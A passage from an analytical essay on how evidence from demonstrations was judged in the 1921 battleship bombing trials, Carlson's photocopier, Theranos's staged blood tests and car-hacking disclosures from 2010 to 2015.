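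Once the scores improved, other officers accepted them but doubted that the improvement would carry over to battle. The men fired in fair weather, from a ship following a line of buoys at a set speed, at a still target less than a mile away. Critics called this "trick shooting". *Training Ranges and Long Range Firing*, a 1904 article, replied that such conditions were necessary for training. It argued that a beginner learns from a miss only if a well-aimed shot would certainly have hit, so the target must be near enough and large enough to ensure this. The article compared practising on a target that is too small or too distant to training a recruit with a blunderbuss.

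But the critics were right that pointers in these tests did not face the hardest problem of a real battle, which was finding the range. The article describes an experiment in which about 30 observers estimated distances by eye. At around 1,200 yards, the highest and lowest guesses could be 1,200 yards apart. Beyond 2,100 yards, no more than one observer on each ship came close enough to hit a target 20 feet high. The article's solution was to have the pointer only aim while specialist officers found the range. High scores at a known distance were therefore good evidence that men could aim, but not that a fleet could hit an enemy several miles away. They were still a good reason to adopt the method, since a ship that knows the range must also aim. The Navy later developed other methods for longer distances. Its 1915 rules had ships opening fire at 18,000 yards, and by the end of the First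 World War, Leary reports, it had mostly replaced aiming by individual pointers with director firing, which controls the guns together from a sight high in the ship.

Some officers also wanted to stop the new practices because they were dangerous. Between 1903 and 1907, explosions occurred in the turrets of four battleships, the *Massachusetts*, *Missouri*, *Kearsarge* and *Georgia*. Leary calls these officers misguided and says that accidents became rare after the Navy changed its turrets and safety rules. The officers' worry was a better reason for caution than the Bureau's experiment because it was based on accidents that had happened at sea.

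### Planning the bombing trials of 1921

Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell had led American air forces in France during the First World War. In early 1921 he told a congressional committee that aircraft could damage, destroy or sink any surface ship the Navy had. The New York Herald noted that he did not propose to abandon battleships "at present", but this qualification soon disappeared from the public debate. Mitchell wanted an air force independent of the Army and Navy, and sinking a battleship would help his case.

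The Navy had already damaged its credibility with an earlier test. In November 1920 it tested bombs on the old battleship *Indiana* and concluded that they were unlikely to destroy or disable a modern battleship. Word then leaked that the airmen had dropped dummies filled with sand and that the Navy had set off explosives where they landed, according to The National Interest's *You Should Know the Exact Day Navy Battleships Became Obsolete*. This looked like cheating, although engineers can learn a good deal about blast damage from charges they place by hand. In February 1921 the secretaries of war and the navy agreed to joint trials on surplus ships.

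The two sides wanted different things from the trials. Captain Johnson, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's aircraft, says in *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (1921) that the Navy already knew an aircraft could sink any ship by bombing it for long enough. It wanted to find out what bombs of each size did to a hull, and how well airmen could find and hit a moving ship. Its rules therefore had aircraft drop small bombs before larger ones, and stop at intervals so that inspectors could go aboard. *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 2* (2019), from Naval Gazing, a history blog openly hostile to Mitchell, says the rules horrified him. He had an officer look into whether the Navy could legally give him orders.

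On 29 June searchers took less than two hours to find the *Iowa*, an old battleship steered by radio, somewhere between 50 and 100 miles offshore. Navy seaplanes then dropped about 80 concrete practice bombs from 4,000 feet, and only two hit, although the ship was making just six knots. Mitchell kept his bombers out of the exercise because their fuel pumps were unreliable on long flights over water. That was a fair reason, but it was also a sign of how far his aircraft were from being able to hunt a fleet.

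Scoring only two hits was weaker evidence against air power than its critics suggested. Most of the misses fell around the bow because the airmen had overestimated the ship's speed. Johnson calculated that 15 of the same bombs, or 19%, would have hit a ship the size of the *Ostfriesland*, the German battleship the airmen attacked in July. The airmen also soon discovered that a bomb could sink a ship without hitting it.

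### How the Ostfriesland sank

By the middle of July aircraft had sunk a German submarine, a destroyer and the light cruiser *Frankfurt*, which took 74 bombs. The attack on the *Ostfriesland* began on 20 July, about 70 miles off the Virginia coast, in front of an audience that included the Secretary of War. Johnson recorded the bombs and the direct hits. (His article gives the first bombs of the second day as 100-pound ones, which must be a misprint, as other accounts put them at 1,000 pounds or slightly more.)

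| Date | Aircraft | Weight of each bomb | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Navy and Marines | 250 lb | 33 | 8 |
| 20 July | Navy | 550 lb | 8 | 4 |
| 20 July | Army | 600 lb | 11 | 1 |
| 21 July | Army | about 1,000 lb | 5 | 3 |
| 21 July | Army | 2,000 lb | 7 | 0 |

The airmen hit with 16 of 64 bombs, or 25%, which was ten times the rate against the *Iowa* but only slightly above the 19% that Johnson calculated for a moving ship of the *Ostfriesland*'s size. The direct hits did little harm because an explosion on an open deck releases most of its force into the air. They tore up the decks and knocked out two hoists that carried ammunition to the smaller guns, but no bomb got through the armour.

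The bombs that missed were more dangerous, because water confines an explosion and a bomb that goes off beside a hull acts like a mine. The ship took in water through her damaged plates overnight, and by morning her stern had sunk three feet. After the 1,000-pound bombs, inspectors found bulkheads close to giving way and water in the engine room, and they left quickly.

The Navy and the Army were each supposed to drop three 2,000-pound bombs from aircraft that afternoon. Naval Gazing reports that Mitchell ordered his pilots to go first, to keep bombing until they had scored twice, and to aim for the water alongside the target ship. His message reached the control ship as his bombers arrived overhead, too late for anyone to object. Three of the seven bombs exploded close enough to do serious damage, and the target ship rolled over and sank 22 minutes after the first bomb fell.

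### Whether the test was too easy

The official observers set out most of the objections themselves. In the report Johnson quotes, they noted that the ship lay at anchor, with no crew to repair damage and no guns or fighters to protect her. The bombers flew low, in good weather, along a line of destroyers that marked the route. The observers thought none of this outweighed the fact that aircraft had sunk every ship they attacked with live bombs. They called the aeroplane "a powerful weapon of offense".

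The lack of a crew probably mattered most on the first day, when the ship flooded slowly. She was already in poor condition. A tug's crew looking for souvenirs had left most of the watertight doors open, and valves had sprung during the tow from port. Naval Gazing argues that any competent crew could have contained the first day's damage, and that the ship would probably then have survived the second day's attack too. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less certain because the last bombs sank her within minutes. Closed doors would have slowed the flooding, but a crew would have had little time for pumping or repairs.

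The lack of defensive gunfire is harder to assess, since nobody yet knew how well ships could shoot at aircraft. If gunfire forced the bombers higher, they would hit less often. The lack of gunfire was a good objection to the claim that bombers would beat a fleet in battle, but it did not apply to Mitchell's simpler claim that bombs could sink a battleship.

Mitchell answered that the rules had also made the test harder for him. The Navy had limited the size and number of his bombs and made him stop for inspections, whereas in war he would have used his heaviest bombs at once. His argument had some merit, because once his pilots ignored the schedule, seven bombs were enough to sink the ship. But the schedule had also helped him, because it gave the leaking, uncrewed ship a night to fill with water.

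He also argued that a warship in battle would be carrying ammunition, which a bomb might set off. The bombs that hit never reached the places where ammunition would have been, so the trials gave this little support, though they did not rule it out. The Navy had meant to begin with armour-piercing bombs, but the cloud was too low to drop them from the height they needed. Johnson explains that a 1,000-pound bomb dropped from 4,000 feet reaches about 500 feet per second, less than half its greatest possible speed. Mitchell's impatience also deprived him of evidence that might have helped him, since nobody could board the ship after it sank to see what his largest bombs had done.

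### What the Joint Board concluded

The Joint Army and Navy Board, which advised both services, published its conclusions on 19 August. It said the bombing tests "do not prove that the battleship is obsolete". According to JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021), which draws on the next day's *New York Tribune*, the Board also accepted that the bombs had been too powerful for the way the target ships were built, but added that darkness, fog or bad weather would make it much harder for aircraft to find ships. According to a press cable in the Dominion's *Chief Defence at Sea* (1921), the report kept the battleship as the country's chief defence at sea while urging the development of air services as "vital adjuncts".

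The Board was not independent, because its members came from the Army's General Staff and the Navy's General Board, and neither service wanted to hand its aircraft to the separate air force that Mitchell was demanding. Even so, its conclusion was sound on the evidence of 1921. The Board accepted that bombers had sunk the battleship and doubted only whether they could do the same to a fleet at war. Mitchell's own report contradicted the Board's and was leaked to the *New York Times*.

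Johnson's defence of the battleship was more precise than the Board's, because he said what would have to change for his argument to fail. Bombers from land could already threaten ships 100 to 200 miles out, so he expected them to replace much of the coastal artillery. Farther out they would need aircraft carriers, and the Navy had none. Heavy bombers could not land on a carrier, and aircraft light enough to do so could not carry a bomb or torpedo that would seriously damage an armoured ship. Until that changed, he thought aircraft posed little threat to battleships in the open ocean. He also warned that any navy that neglected aviation would be in serious danger.

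A later test supported the doubters. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 stopped work on many battleships, including the unfinished *Washington*, which had much better underwater protection than the *Ostfriesland*. In 1924 the Navy set off charges beside her to simulate three 1,000-pound bombs and two torpedoes. She stayed afloat for three days in heavy seas with nobody aboard to repair her. Her armoured deck then stopped a 1,444-pound armour-piercing bomb, and another battleship had to sink her with gunfire. The Navy had an obvious interest in this result and did not invite Mitchell, but using a new ship removed the main objection to the *Ostfriesland* test, that the target was old and in bad repair.

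### Carriers and the Second World War

The Navy was buying carriers while its boards were defending the battleship, which was a sensible way to prepare for the possibility that Mitchell was right without assuming that he was. The bombing trials were at most part of the reason for this investment, although Little Rock Air Force Base credits them with persuading naval leaders to make it. Congress had approved the conversion of a coal ship into the first American carrier, the *Langley*, in 1919, and President Harding had backed a separate aviation bureau within the Navy before the bombing began. The *Langley* entered service in 1922, and two much larger carriers followed in 1927, built on the hulls of battlecruisers that the treaty had cancelled.

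Some of the Navy's arguments held up less well. Time's *Direct Hits* reports a naval board's argument that aircraft flying high enough to be fairly safe from gunfire would seldom hit a ship, that bombs dropped from lower down could not pierce modern deck armour, and that explosions alongside a ship were no great danger to a modern hull. Both sides had argued mostly about bombs, but in the Second World War aircraft sank battleships mainly with torpedoes. The 1921 trials had not included torpedo aircraft, and Mitchell thought torpedoes inefficient because so little of their weight was explosive.

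In November 1940 British carrier aircraft torpedoed three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto. On 10 December 1941 Japanese aircraft from bases in Indochina sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the battlecruiser *Repulse*, mostly with torpedoes. Both ships were under way, fully crewed and firing back, so the objections to the *Ostfriesland* trial no longer applied. Naval Gazing is right that battleships were hard for aircraft to sink. In April 1945 the Americans sent several hundred carrier aircraft against the Japanese *Yamato* and needed about ten torpedoes to sink her. But they had enough aircraft to do this, and by then carriers had replaced battleships as the most important ships in the fleet. The Joint Board's doubt was reasonable in 1921 but wrong twenty years later, because aircraft could by then carry heavy weapons far out to sea, which Johnson had said they would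 need to do.

Ordinary high-level bombing of moving ships remained as inaccurate as the *Iowa* trial had suggested. At Midway in June 1942, Army B-17s hit none of the Japanese carriers, while Navy dive bombers destroyed four. But Mitchell's point about ammunition proved sound at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, when a Japanese armour-piercing bomb made from a battleship shell set off the forward magazine of the *Arizona* and killed more than a thousand of her crew. The armour-piercing bombs that low cloud had kept the Navy from dropping on the *Ostfriesland* were also made from battleship shells.

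## Investors who refused the photocopier and investors who believed Theranos

The American officers who argued over gunnery and bombing were testing weapons that the government already owned, but an independent inventor has to persuade somebody to pay for the next stage, usually with a demonstration that the inventor controls. Between 1939 and 1944 Chester Carlson, a patent lawyer in New York, offered companies a new way to copy documents, and more than 20 turned him down. Between 2013 and 2015 Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million for a machine that could not do what its executives said. An investor who went by appearances would have rejected Carlson because his genuine copies were smudged, and backed Theranos because its fake demonstrations ran smoothly.

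### How xerography works

When Carlson's employer, P. R. Mallory, needed a copy of a patent drawing, an outside firm had to photograph it, which could take a day. Carlson wanted a machine that would do the job in the office. According to *Copies in Seconds* (Owen, 2005), Carlson ruled out ordinary photography, reasoning that Eastman Kodak's researchers would already have found any way to print photographs on plain paper. He turned to photoconductors, materials that hold an electric charge in the dark and lose it in the light. His process, later named xerography from the Greek for "dry writing", has five main steps.

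1. Charge: in the dark, the operator spreads static electricity evenly over a metal plate coated with a photoconductor.
2. Expose: a lamp and lens project an image of the page onto the plate. The white paper reflects light, which drains the charge from the matching parts of the plate. The black print reflects very little, so a charge remains in the shape of the letters.
3. Dust: a powder with the opposite charge sticks to the letters and nowhere else.
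4. Transfer: the operator lays paper over the plate and charges the back of it, which pulls the powder across.
5. Fuse: heat melts the powder onto the paper.

Carlson first saw this work on 22 October 1938, in a rented room in Astoria, New York. His assistant Otto Kornei, an out-of-work Austrian physicist, rubbed a sulphur-coated zinc plate with a handkerchief to charge it. He laid a transparent ruler on top, shone a lamp on it for ten seconds and dusted the plate with fine plant spores. Every line and number on the ruler appeared. Kornei wiped the plate and did the same with a glass slide on which he had inked the date and place. After repeating this several times, the two men pressed waxed paper onto the spores and warmed it to make the image permanent.

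The experiment showed that the principle worked and that a plate could be used again. But it was still far from copying an office letter, because the plate was the size of a business card, the light had shone through the original instead of reflecting off a printed page, and the copy was on waxed paper. Kornei knew the experiment best, and Carlson had promised him at least a tenth of any proceeds. Yet he later recalled thinking, "We've done the job and it isn't much good," and he soon left for another job.

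### The early refusals

In *My Years with Xerox*, Dessauer (1971) counts 21 large companies whose technicians saw Carlson's invention, including IBM, General Electric, the Radio Corporation of America and Remington Rand. Smithsonian magazine's *Making Copies* adds Kodak, and the American Physical Society (APS) adds a government body, the National Inventors Council. John Dessauer later ran research at the company that developed the copier, but he did not learn of the invention until 1945, so his account of the earlier demonstrations is second-hand. It also gets the name of Carlson's first wife wrong.

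According to Dessauer, some companies had no interest in any new copying device. Engineers who saw the apparatus said it would never work, and that few people would want it if it did, because offices already had carbon paper and photographic copies. The demonstrations gave them good reason to doubt the machine, since images smudged and heat sometimes blistered and discoloured the paper.

IBM was interested in Carlson's invention at first. In March 1941 its director of market research asked for a demonstration, according to Xerox Nostalgia's *Chester Carlson’s first xerographic apparatus* (2024). Carlson had paid a Brooklyn workshop to build an automatic model, but it did not run. A second machinist got it to form an image on its drum, but it could not put the image on paper and broke down after a few operations. Carlson repeatedly put off IBM's requests to see it. He had no working photocopier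 to show IBM in 1941, although people often cite IBM as a company that failed to see the photocopier's value.

The companies were therefore right to doubt that Carlson had a usable machine. They had less reason to doubt the principle, because they could have tested it without trusting him. His main patent, issued in 1942, described the whole process in about a dozen pages, the materials were cheap, and a company with a laboratory could have repeated the Astoria experiment in an afternoon. But even if the experiment worked, building a usable machine would have taken years of expensive engineering, and a company could reasonably decide to spend its money elsewhere.

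### Battelle's $3,000 and Haloid's licence

In 1944 Russell Dayton, an engineer from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Ohio, visited Carlson about another patent and became interested in his copies. Carlson gave his usual demonstration at Battelle. Dayton told his colleagues that, although it looked crude, none of them had ever seen a dry copy made without a chemical reaction.

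Roland Schaffert, who ran Battelle's graphic arts division, wrote a one-page assessment that separated what the demonstration had shown from what it had not. He thought success would depend on getting a sharp electrical image and then finding a way to make it printable. He called the process "a good research gamble", partly because early experiments would probably show whether it could work. Battelle put in $3,000, about 1.4% of its yearly endowment income, in return for most of any royalties. Dayton later said that at least half the people there who knew about the project thought it was stupid. They may have been right that it would probably fail, but it could still be worth trying at that price. When the money ran out, Battelle added $10,000.

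Other companies still declined. Schaffert showed the process to a Kodak researcher, who replied that his company cared only about film and cameras. In April 1945 Kodak's bulletin of technical abstracts summarised an article about Carlson's invention. Dessauer read the summary at the Haloid Company, a small maker of photographic paper that, like Kodak, was based in Rochester, New York. Haloid was losing ground to competitors and needed a new product.

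Haloid's future president, Joseph Wilson, asked two outside engineers to spend a day with Carlson. He and Dessauer then went to Ohio and worked alongside Battelle's staff. This was a much better test than watching a prepared demonstration, because they could see which steps went wrong. Wilson also commissioned a market survey, but it settled little because the businesses wanted to know how big, fast and expensive the copier would be, and nobody could tell them. The licence took effect in January 1947. Dessauer says Haloid paid $25,000 a year to support research, while Smithsonian magazine reports $10,000 for a one-year licence.

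At the end of the 1940s, a company that had refused Carlson because his process was too clumsy for an office was still right. Haloid's first copier, the Model A of 1949, needed more than forty manual operations, according to The Henry Ford's *Light and Static*, and a practised operator took three or four minutes per copy. The first offices to try it all sent it back. It survived because it turned out to be good at making cheap masters for printing presses.

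### The 914 and the advice to IBM

Ten years later Haloid had a machine that made seven copies a minute on ordinary paper at the push of a button. It was called the 914 because it could handle paper up to nine inches by fourteen. Myers, in *Xerography*, puts the development cost at $12.5 million, equal to all of Haloid's profits for a decade. Wilson thought the risk of failure was so great that he refused money from friends who wanted to invest.

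Haloid asked Kodak, General Electric and IBM to share the risk as larger partners, but all three declined. IBM had commissioned a study from Arthur D. Little, a respected consulting firm, and the business scholars Chesbrough and Rosenbloom quote its 1959 report. The consultants accepted that the machine worked, praised its versatility and thought it might suit a few specialised uses admirably. But they could not find a job for which it was clearly better than other equipment, and concluded that it "has no future in the office-copying-equipment market". By this time the companies accepted that the machine could make copies but doubted that many people would want it to.

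The consultants' figures were reasonable. Office copiers typically sold for about $300, and the average one made 15 to 20 copies a day. The 914 would cost about $2,000 to build and was no cheaper to run. The consultants assumed that customers would have to buy it outright, as they did other copiers, and few offices would pay thousands of dollars to make 20 copies a day.

Haloid leased it instead. A customer paid $95 a month for the machine, servicing and 2,000 copies, plus four cents for each additional copy, and could cancel with 15 days' notice. The table applies these terms to different rates of use, assuming 20 working days a month. The last column leaves out Haloid's costs for servicing and sales.

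| Copies per day | Customer's monthly bill | Cost per copy | Time for payments to cover the $2,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $95 | 24 cents | 21 months |
| 100 | $95 | 4.8 cents | 21 months |
| 500 | $415 | 4.2 cents | 5 months |
| 2,000 | $1,615 | 4.0 cents | 5 to 6 weeks |

At 20 copies a day, the 914 was a poor bargain even on a lease, so the consultants were right about offices at the time. But they wrongly assumed that offices would keep copying at the same rate. Haloid's people also underestimated demand, though less severely. In the mid-1950s Carlson worried that few businesses would ever need 100 copies a day, and Haloid's engineers guessed that the heaviest users might reach 500 at busy times. The first customers, who received their machines from March 1960, made 2,000 to 3,000 a day. Copying had become so easy, and the copies so much more readable, that people copied things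 they would never have bothered with before.

A survey could hardly have predicted this, because respondents had to say how they would use a machine they had never had. A better test would have been to put copiers in ordinary offices and count the copies. Fifty machines would have cost about $100,000 to build, less than 1% of what Haloid spent on development. IBM could not have run such a trial in early 1959, when engineers were still fixing faults in the last prototypes. But it could have asked Haloid for an option to join later, much as the French War Ministry had paid the Wrights for time to investigate.

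Other investors believed in the machine but thought the company was overpriced. Wilson impressed the editors of *Forbes* when he spoke to them in 1957, but one thought that shares at 40 times earnings already reflected ten years of good news. By 1965 the shares had risen more than 4,000%. IBM's head, Thomas Watson, changed his mind sooner. According to Dessauer, Watson saw the copier demonstrated on television and rang Wilson the next day to suggest working together. Haloid, which soon renamed itself Xerox, turned him down.

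### What Theranos showed Walgreens and its investors

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani became its president in 2009. They said the company's portable analyser could run almost any laboratory test on a few drops of blood from a finger. In March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued both of them and the company for fraud. The SEC's complaint against Balwani (SEC, 2018) gives the fullest description of the demonstrations, and refers to the pharmacy chain Walgreens as "Pharmacy A".

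In 2010 Holmes and Balwani told Walgreens the Theranos analyser could do about 90% of what a large central laboratory could. Balwani showed an executive a prototype and said military helicopters were using it. Walgreens signed a contract that July. The working analyser could run only one type of test, on one sample at a time, and its replacement, the miniLab, was not ready for commercial use.

The miniLab was still not ready in the summer of 2013, weeks before the service was due to open in Walgreens stores. Theranos engineers began modifying other companies' analysers to accept small samples. In July and August, Walgreens executives came for demonstrations. Staff pricked the executives' fingers in a room where Holmes had ordered both kinds of Theranos machine displayed, then secretly ran some of the samples on the modified analysers. The Press Herald reports that Holmes also led executives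 past a room full of miniLabs that could not be used for clinical testing. At the end of the year, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early.

After a meeting with Holmes, investors gave a drop of blood, and an employee either put it into a Theranos machine or carried it away. The investors assumed that the Theranos machine had produced the result they received, but it often came from another company's machine. Some investors took a doctor's order to a Walgreens store to try the service. Holmes told staff to remove from these orders any tests that Theranos could not do from a finger prick, so the company controlled even these seemingly independent trials.

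Investors also received a binder of supporting material. The table compares some of what they heard with what the SEC alleged.

| Subject | What investors heard | What the SEC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos's own analyser | It could process more than 1,000 medical billing codes | It ran 12 of the 200 or more tests offered to patients |
| Military use | Deployed in Afghanistan and on medical helicopters | Used in one burn study, with about $300,000 from three contracts |
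| Revenue in 2014 | More than $100 million | Little more than $100,000 |
| Approval by the drug regulator | Theranos was seeking it voluntarily | The regulator had said it was necessary |

The binder included admiring articles from *Fortune*, *Wired* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The reporters had got their information from interviews with Holmes, so the articles added almost nothing to what she told investors herself. Editors had made a similar mistake when they treated other newspapers' silence as independent evidence that the Wrights had not flown.

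### What the SEC and the criminal trials established

In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on conventional machines. Regulators then raised serious concerns about the accuracy of Theranos's own machines, and the company withdrew two years of results, according to News Sniffer's *Theranos and its founder Elizabeth Holmes charged with 'massive fraud'*. Fortune (2018) reported that Theranos and Holmes settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations, while Balwani fought the case. The civil case against Holmes therefore ended without a finding of fraud against her.

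In January 2022 a federal jury in California convicted Holmes of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud, all for deceiving investors. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. In July another jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, which covered both investors and patients. Holmes was sentenced to just over 11 years in prison and Balwani to almost 13.

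Evidence at Holmes's trial also showed how little some investors had checked. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment for the DeVos family, testified that her firm had hired no outside experts to examine the technology and had been careful not to upset Holmes. Holmes admitted adding the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies to reports that Theranos had written. Peterson had thought that Pfizer wrote the report bearing its logo, a mistake that a call to Pfizer could have corrected.

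A consultant for Walgreens asked to see Theranos's laboratory and to compare its results with a hospital's, according to John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed Theranos. Theranos refused, and Walgreens went ahead anyway, partly because an executive feared that a rival chain would get the deal and the machine would turn out to work. That fear was a reason to take the claim seriously, but it was also a reason to insist on the comparison, which would have cost very little next to a $100 million fee. In 2011 Walgreens did press Theranos about whether the miniLab needed regulatory approval, and changed the contract as a result, but this legal question did not address whether the machine worked.

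### Checks that would have exposed the machine

Honest companies also prepare their demonstrations. When Haloid rehearsed for the television broadcast that impressed Watson, the copy came out too faint to see. Wilson had fresh powder flown in from Rochester, and it reached the studio with five minutes to spare. Early 914s sometimes scorched paper, so Haloid fitted each one with a small fire extinguisher and labelled it a "scorch eliminator". Viewers and customers got a flattering picture of the machine's reliability, but the copy that viewers saw came from the machine in front of them, whereas Theranos had swapped the machine.

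An investor could have caught this by choosing the tests and refusing to let the blood out of sight. If the machine could run 12 tests out of 200, the chance that it could run three picked at random from the list was

(12 ÷ 200) × (11 ÷ 199) × (10 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.00017,

or about one in 6,000. An investor with no medical training could have drawn the three tests from a hat, asked an employee to put the sample into the Theranos machine, and stayed beside it until the results appeared.

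Sending half of each sample to an ordinary laboratory would have been a useful check on accuracy, but it might have missed the deception, because a competitor's analyser in a back room could have produced the correct result. A store visit was also a weak check if the staff knew who was coming. An unannounced customer with a full doctor's order would have learned more. Investors could also have checked the financial records. In October 2014, Balwani was telling investors to expect at least $120 million in revenue that year, while the firm valuing the company's shares was using a forecast of about $1 million.

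The random draw would have been unfair to Carlson in 1941, because his machine would have failed it even though his idea was sound. He wanted money to develop a principle, so the right check was to reproduce it and identify the unsolved problems, as Schaffert did. Theranos was selling a finished product, and investors needed to check whether it already worked. The SEC drew the same distinction after suing Theranos, telling innovators to be truthful about "what their technology can do today" as opposed to what they hope for.

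### How frauds make honest inventors harder to believe

A fraud can choose how good its demonstration looks, while an honest inventor has to show whatever the machine does that day. After a case like Theranos, investors therefore have reason to put less weight on a smooth performance. In the earlier Bayesian example, a device that passed had a 15% chance of being real, on the assumption that 5% of false devices appeared to pass. Suppose that investors learn that staged demonstrations are commoner than they thought, and now expect 10% of false devices to pass. With the other figures unchanged, the chance falls to

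(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.08.

In that example, any claim with more than a 10% chance of being true was worth acting on. An honest inventor's claim would now fall below that threshold, even with the same device and the same successful demonstration. An investor would be sensible to turn the inventor down, and the inventor would lose the investment because of somebody else's fraud.

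It is harder to say how much one scandal should change an investor's judgment. Theranos is a good reason to doubt demonstrations in which the machine is closed or the samples are taken out of the room, but a weak reason to doubt a process like Carlson's, in which an observer can carry out every step. Long prison sentences may also deter some frauds, which would make later demonstrations more trustworthy.

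An inventor can regain trust by passing a second, independent test. At the original example's pass rates, that would raise the chance that the device works from 8% to about 62%. But somebody has to pay for the test, and the inventor may have to reveal how the device works. Revealing this was easier for Carlson once he had his patent than for the Wrights in 1905, who were still waiting for theirs. Refusing a close inspection therefore doesn't prove fraud, but it leaves the buyer with little evidence.

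An inventor who needs to keep a device secret can offer to bear the loss if it fails. The Wrights asked for payment only after a successful trial flight, and Haloid offered a lease that a disappointed customer could cancel in two weeks, whereas Theranos took its investors' money in advance.

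## Car hacking from 2010 to 2015: why the last demonstration led to a recall

Between 2010 and 2015, two groups of American security researchers showed that they could take control of cars made by General Motors (GM), Ford, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler. Both groups wanted the carmakers to spend money on cars they had already sold. Only Fiat Chrysler recalled any, in July 2015, two days after a magazine described how two researchers had cut the engine of a moving Jeep from miles away. The industry and the regulator were the same throughout, and the capability was often similar, so the case comes close to a natural experiment on what makes decision makers respond.

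### Control through a cable, 2010

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that exchange messages over a shared internal network. In May 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published a paper showing that they could override the driver's control of the brakes and engine after connecting to that network in an ordinary car. *The New York Times*, *New Scientist* and *Popular Mechanics* covered the work, according to UW Security and Privacy's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010).

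Critics replied that an attacker would have to get inside the car first, and that anyone who could do that could cut the brake lines instead. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues called the criticism "justifiable" in the team's next paper, *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. It was a sound reason to doubt that the demonstration would carry over to real crime, because it identified a specific difference between the two. Needing a cable would also limit an attacker to one car at a time.

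### The warning to General Motors

The team had already found a way to break in without the cable. *Millions of General Motors' cars were vulnerable to hackers* (Cluley, 2015) reports that the team warned GM in spring 2010 that millions of its cars and trucks could be attacked remotely. The researchers had got in through OnStar, the GM service that calls for help after a crash. SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw that allowed remote control* adds that they told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and that they could control everything in a 2009 Chevrolet Impala except the steering.

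They presented the results in March 2011 to a National Academy of Sciences committee, which CAESS's *FAQ* identifies as the one on electronic vehicle controls and unintended acceleration. They published the paper in August without naming the car's maker. In one trial, a single command made two cars more than 1,000 miles apart chime at the same moment; the researchers limited the command to a chime for safety. In another, they made their car unlock itself and start, so that an accomplice with no technical skill could drive it. They also recorded conversations inside the car.

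This answered the objection about the cable. The remaining objection was that no criminal was known to have done any of it, and the researchers themselves called talk of terrorists disabling thousands of cars "highly speculative". But they pointed out that personal computer makers had waited for high-profile attacks before taking security seriously, and they hoped carmakers would not do the same.

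GM seems to have believed the researchers, since it tried several times to fix the flaw. Softpedia reports that in 2011 GM worked with the phone company Verizon to stop OnStar from connecting to any computers but GM's own, but this did not work. Later attempts left some vehicles exposed. Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability* dates the complete repair to late 2014, while Softpedia says GM sent the final update over the air in early 2015. GM explained that in 2010 it had not been organised to deal with such a problem.

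That is believable, because Checkoway and colleagues found that carmakers bought finished components from suppliers and often could not see the software inside them. Nearly all the flaws were at points where one company's code met another's. *Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2016), by Congress's auditors, the GAO, reports that a car takes about five years to design and that few makers could update their software remotely even in 2015. So GM delayed partly because it believed the demonstration but had no way to act on it. Still, five years is a long time for a company of GM's size to go without building one, and nobody outside was pressing it to hurry. The 2011 paper had reported that many of the flaws "have or will soon be addressed", and owners did not know that their cars had any.

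### Ford, Toyota and the cable again

In 2013 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, two security engineers who were not part of the university team, took control of a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius. Cool Hunting's *Hackers Wirelessly Control a Jeep* reports that they sat in the back with laptops wired into the car while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove. Greenberg's *Forbes* article named both makers. Ford replied that the attack had required prolonged physical access to the vehicle. Toyota said it focused on keeping out attackers without such access.

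Ford and Toyota were right that the 2013 demonstration had not shown a remote attack. Their replies would have been good ones in 2010, but they were much weaker by 2013 because the university team had shown two years earlier that an attacker could get into a car remotely. Miller and Valasek were studying what an attacker could do once inside. Their test did not show whether Ford's or Toyota's cars could keep an intruder out, and the 2011 paper was a good reason to check, so the lack of a remote attack in the test should not have reassured the companies much.

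### The Jeep on the highway

Miller and Valasek then spent a year working on internet-connected cars. In July 2015 Greenberg, now at the technology magazine *Wired*, drove a Jeep Cherokee down a highway outside St. Louis while the two men sat miles away. They turned up the stereo, switched on the wipers and killed the engine, according to PBS News Hour. Later they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep went into a ditch.

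Fiat Chrysler agreed to a recall on 23 July 2015, two days after the article appeared, but work on the weakness had begun long before. According to FCA US (2015), a chronology that Fiat Chrysler's American company gave the regulator, an outside tester found the weakness in January 2014 and the supplier started work at once. New cars began to receive improvements that July, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait another year. On 14 July 2015, a week before the article, a company committee approved free software updates for all affected owners. The company telephoned NHTSA the next day and released the update the day after that. Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with Fiat Chrysler for almost nine months, according to Greenberg's article, and were about to present them at a conference, which may well have hurried the company.

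NHTSA received the researchers' own account on 20 July (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2015) and asked for a recall the next day. Fiat Chrysler's committee decided that the weakness was not legally a safety defect but agreed to a recall out of "an abundance of caution". By then Sprint, the cars' mobile network, had blocked the route the researchers had used. Fox News called the recall the first prompted by hacking.

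| Demonstration | Who saw it | Maker named at the time | Main objection | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, by cable | Readers of the paper and the press | No | An attacker must first get into the car | No recall | – |
| 2011, remote | GM and NHTSA privately from 2010, a National Academy committee, readers of the paper | No | No known attacks outside research | Failed and partial repairs, then a full one; no recall | Nearly five years |
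| 2013, by cable | A journalist at the wheel and his readers | Ford and Toyota | It needed a cable | No recall | – |
| 2015, remote | A journalist at the wheel, his readers and NHTSA | Jeep | No real attacks, so no defect | Network block and recall of 1.4 million vehicles | Two days from the article, 18 months from the company's first test |

Counting from when each company learned of its flaw, GM took nearly five years and Fiat Chrysler took eighteen months, about a third as long. The common comparison of five years with two days uses different starting points for the two companies.

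### What NHTSA did after the recall

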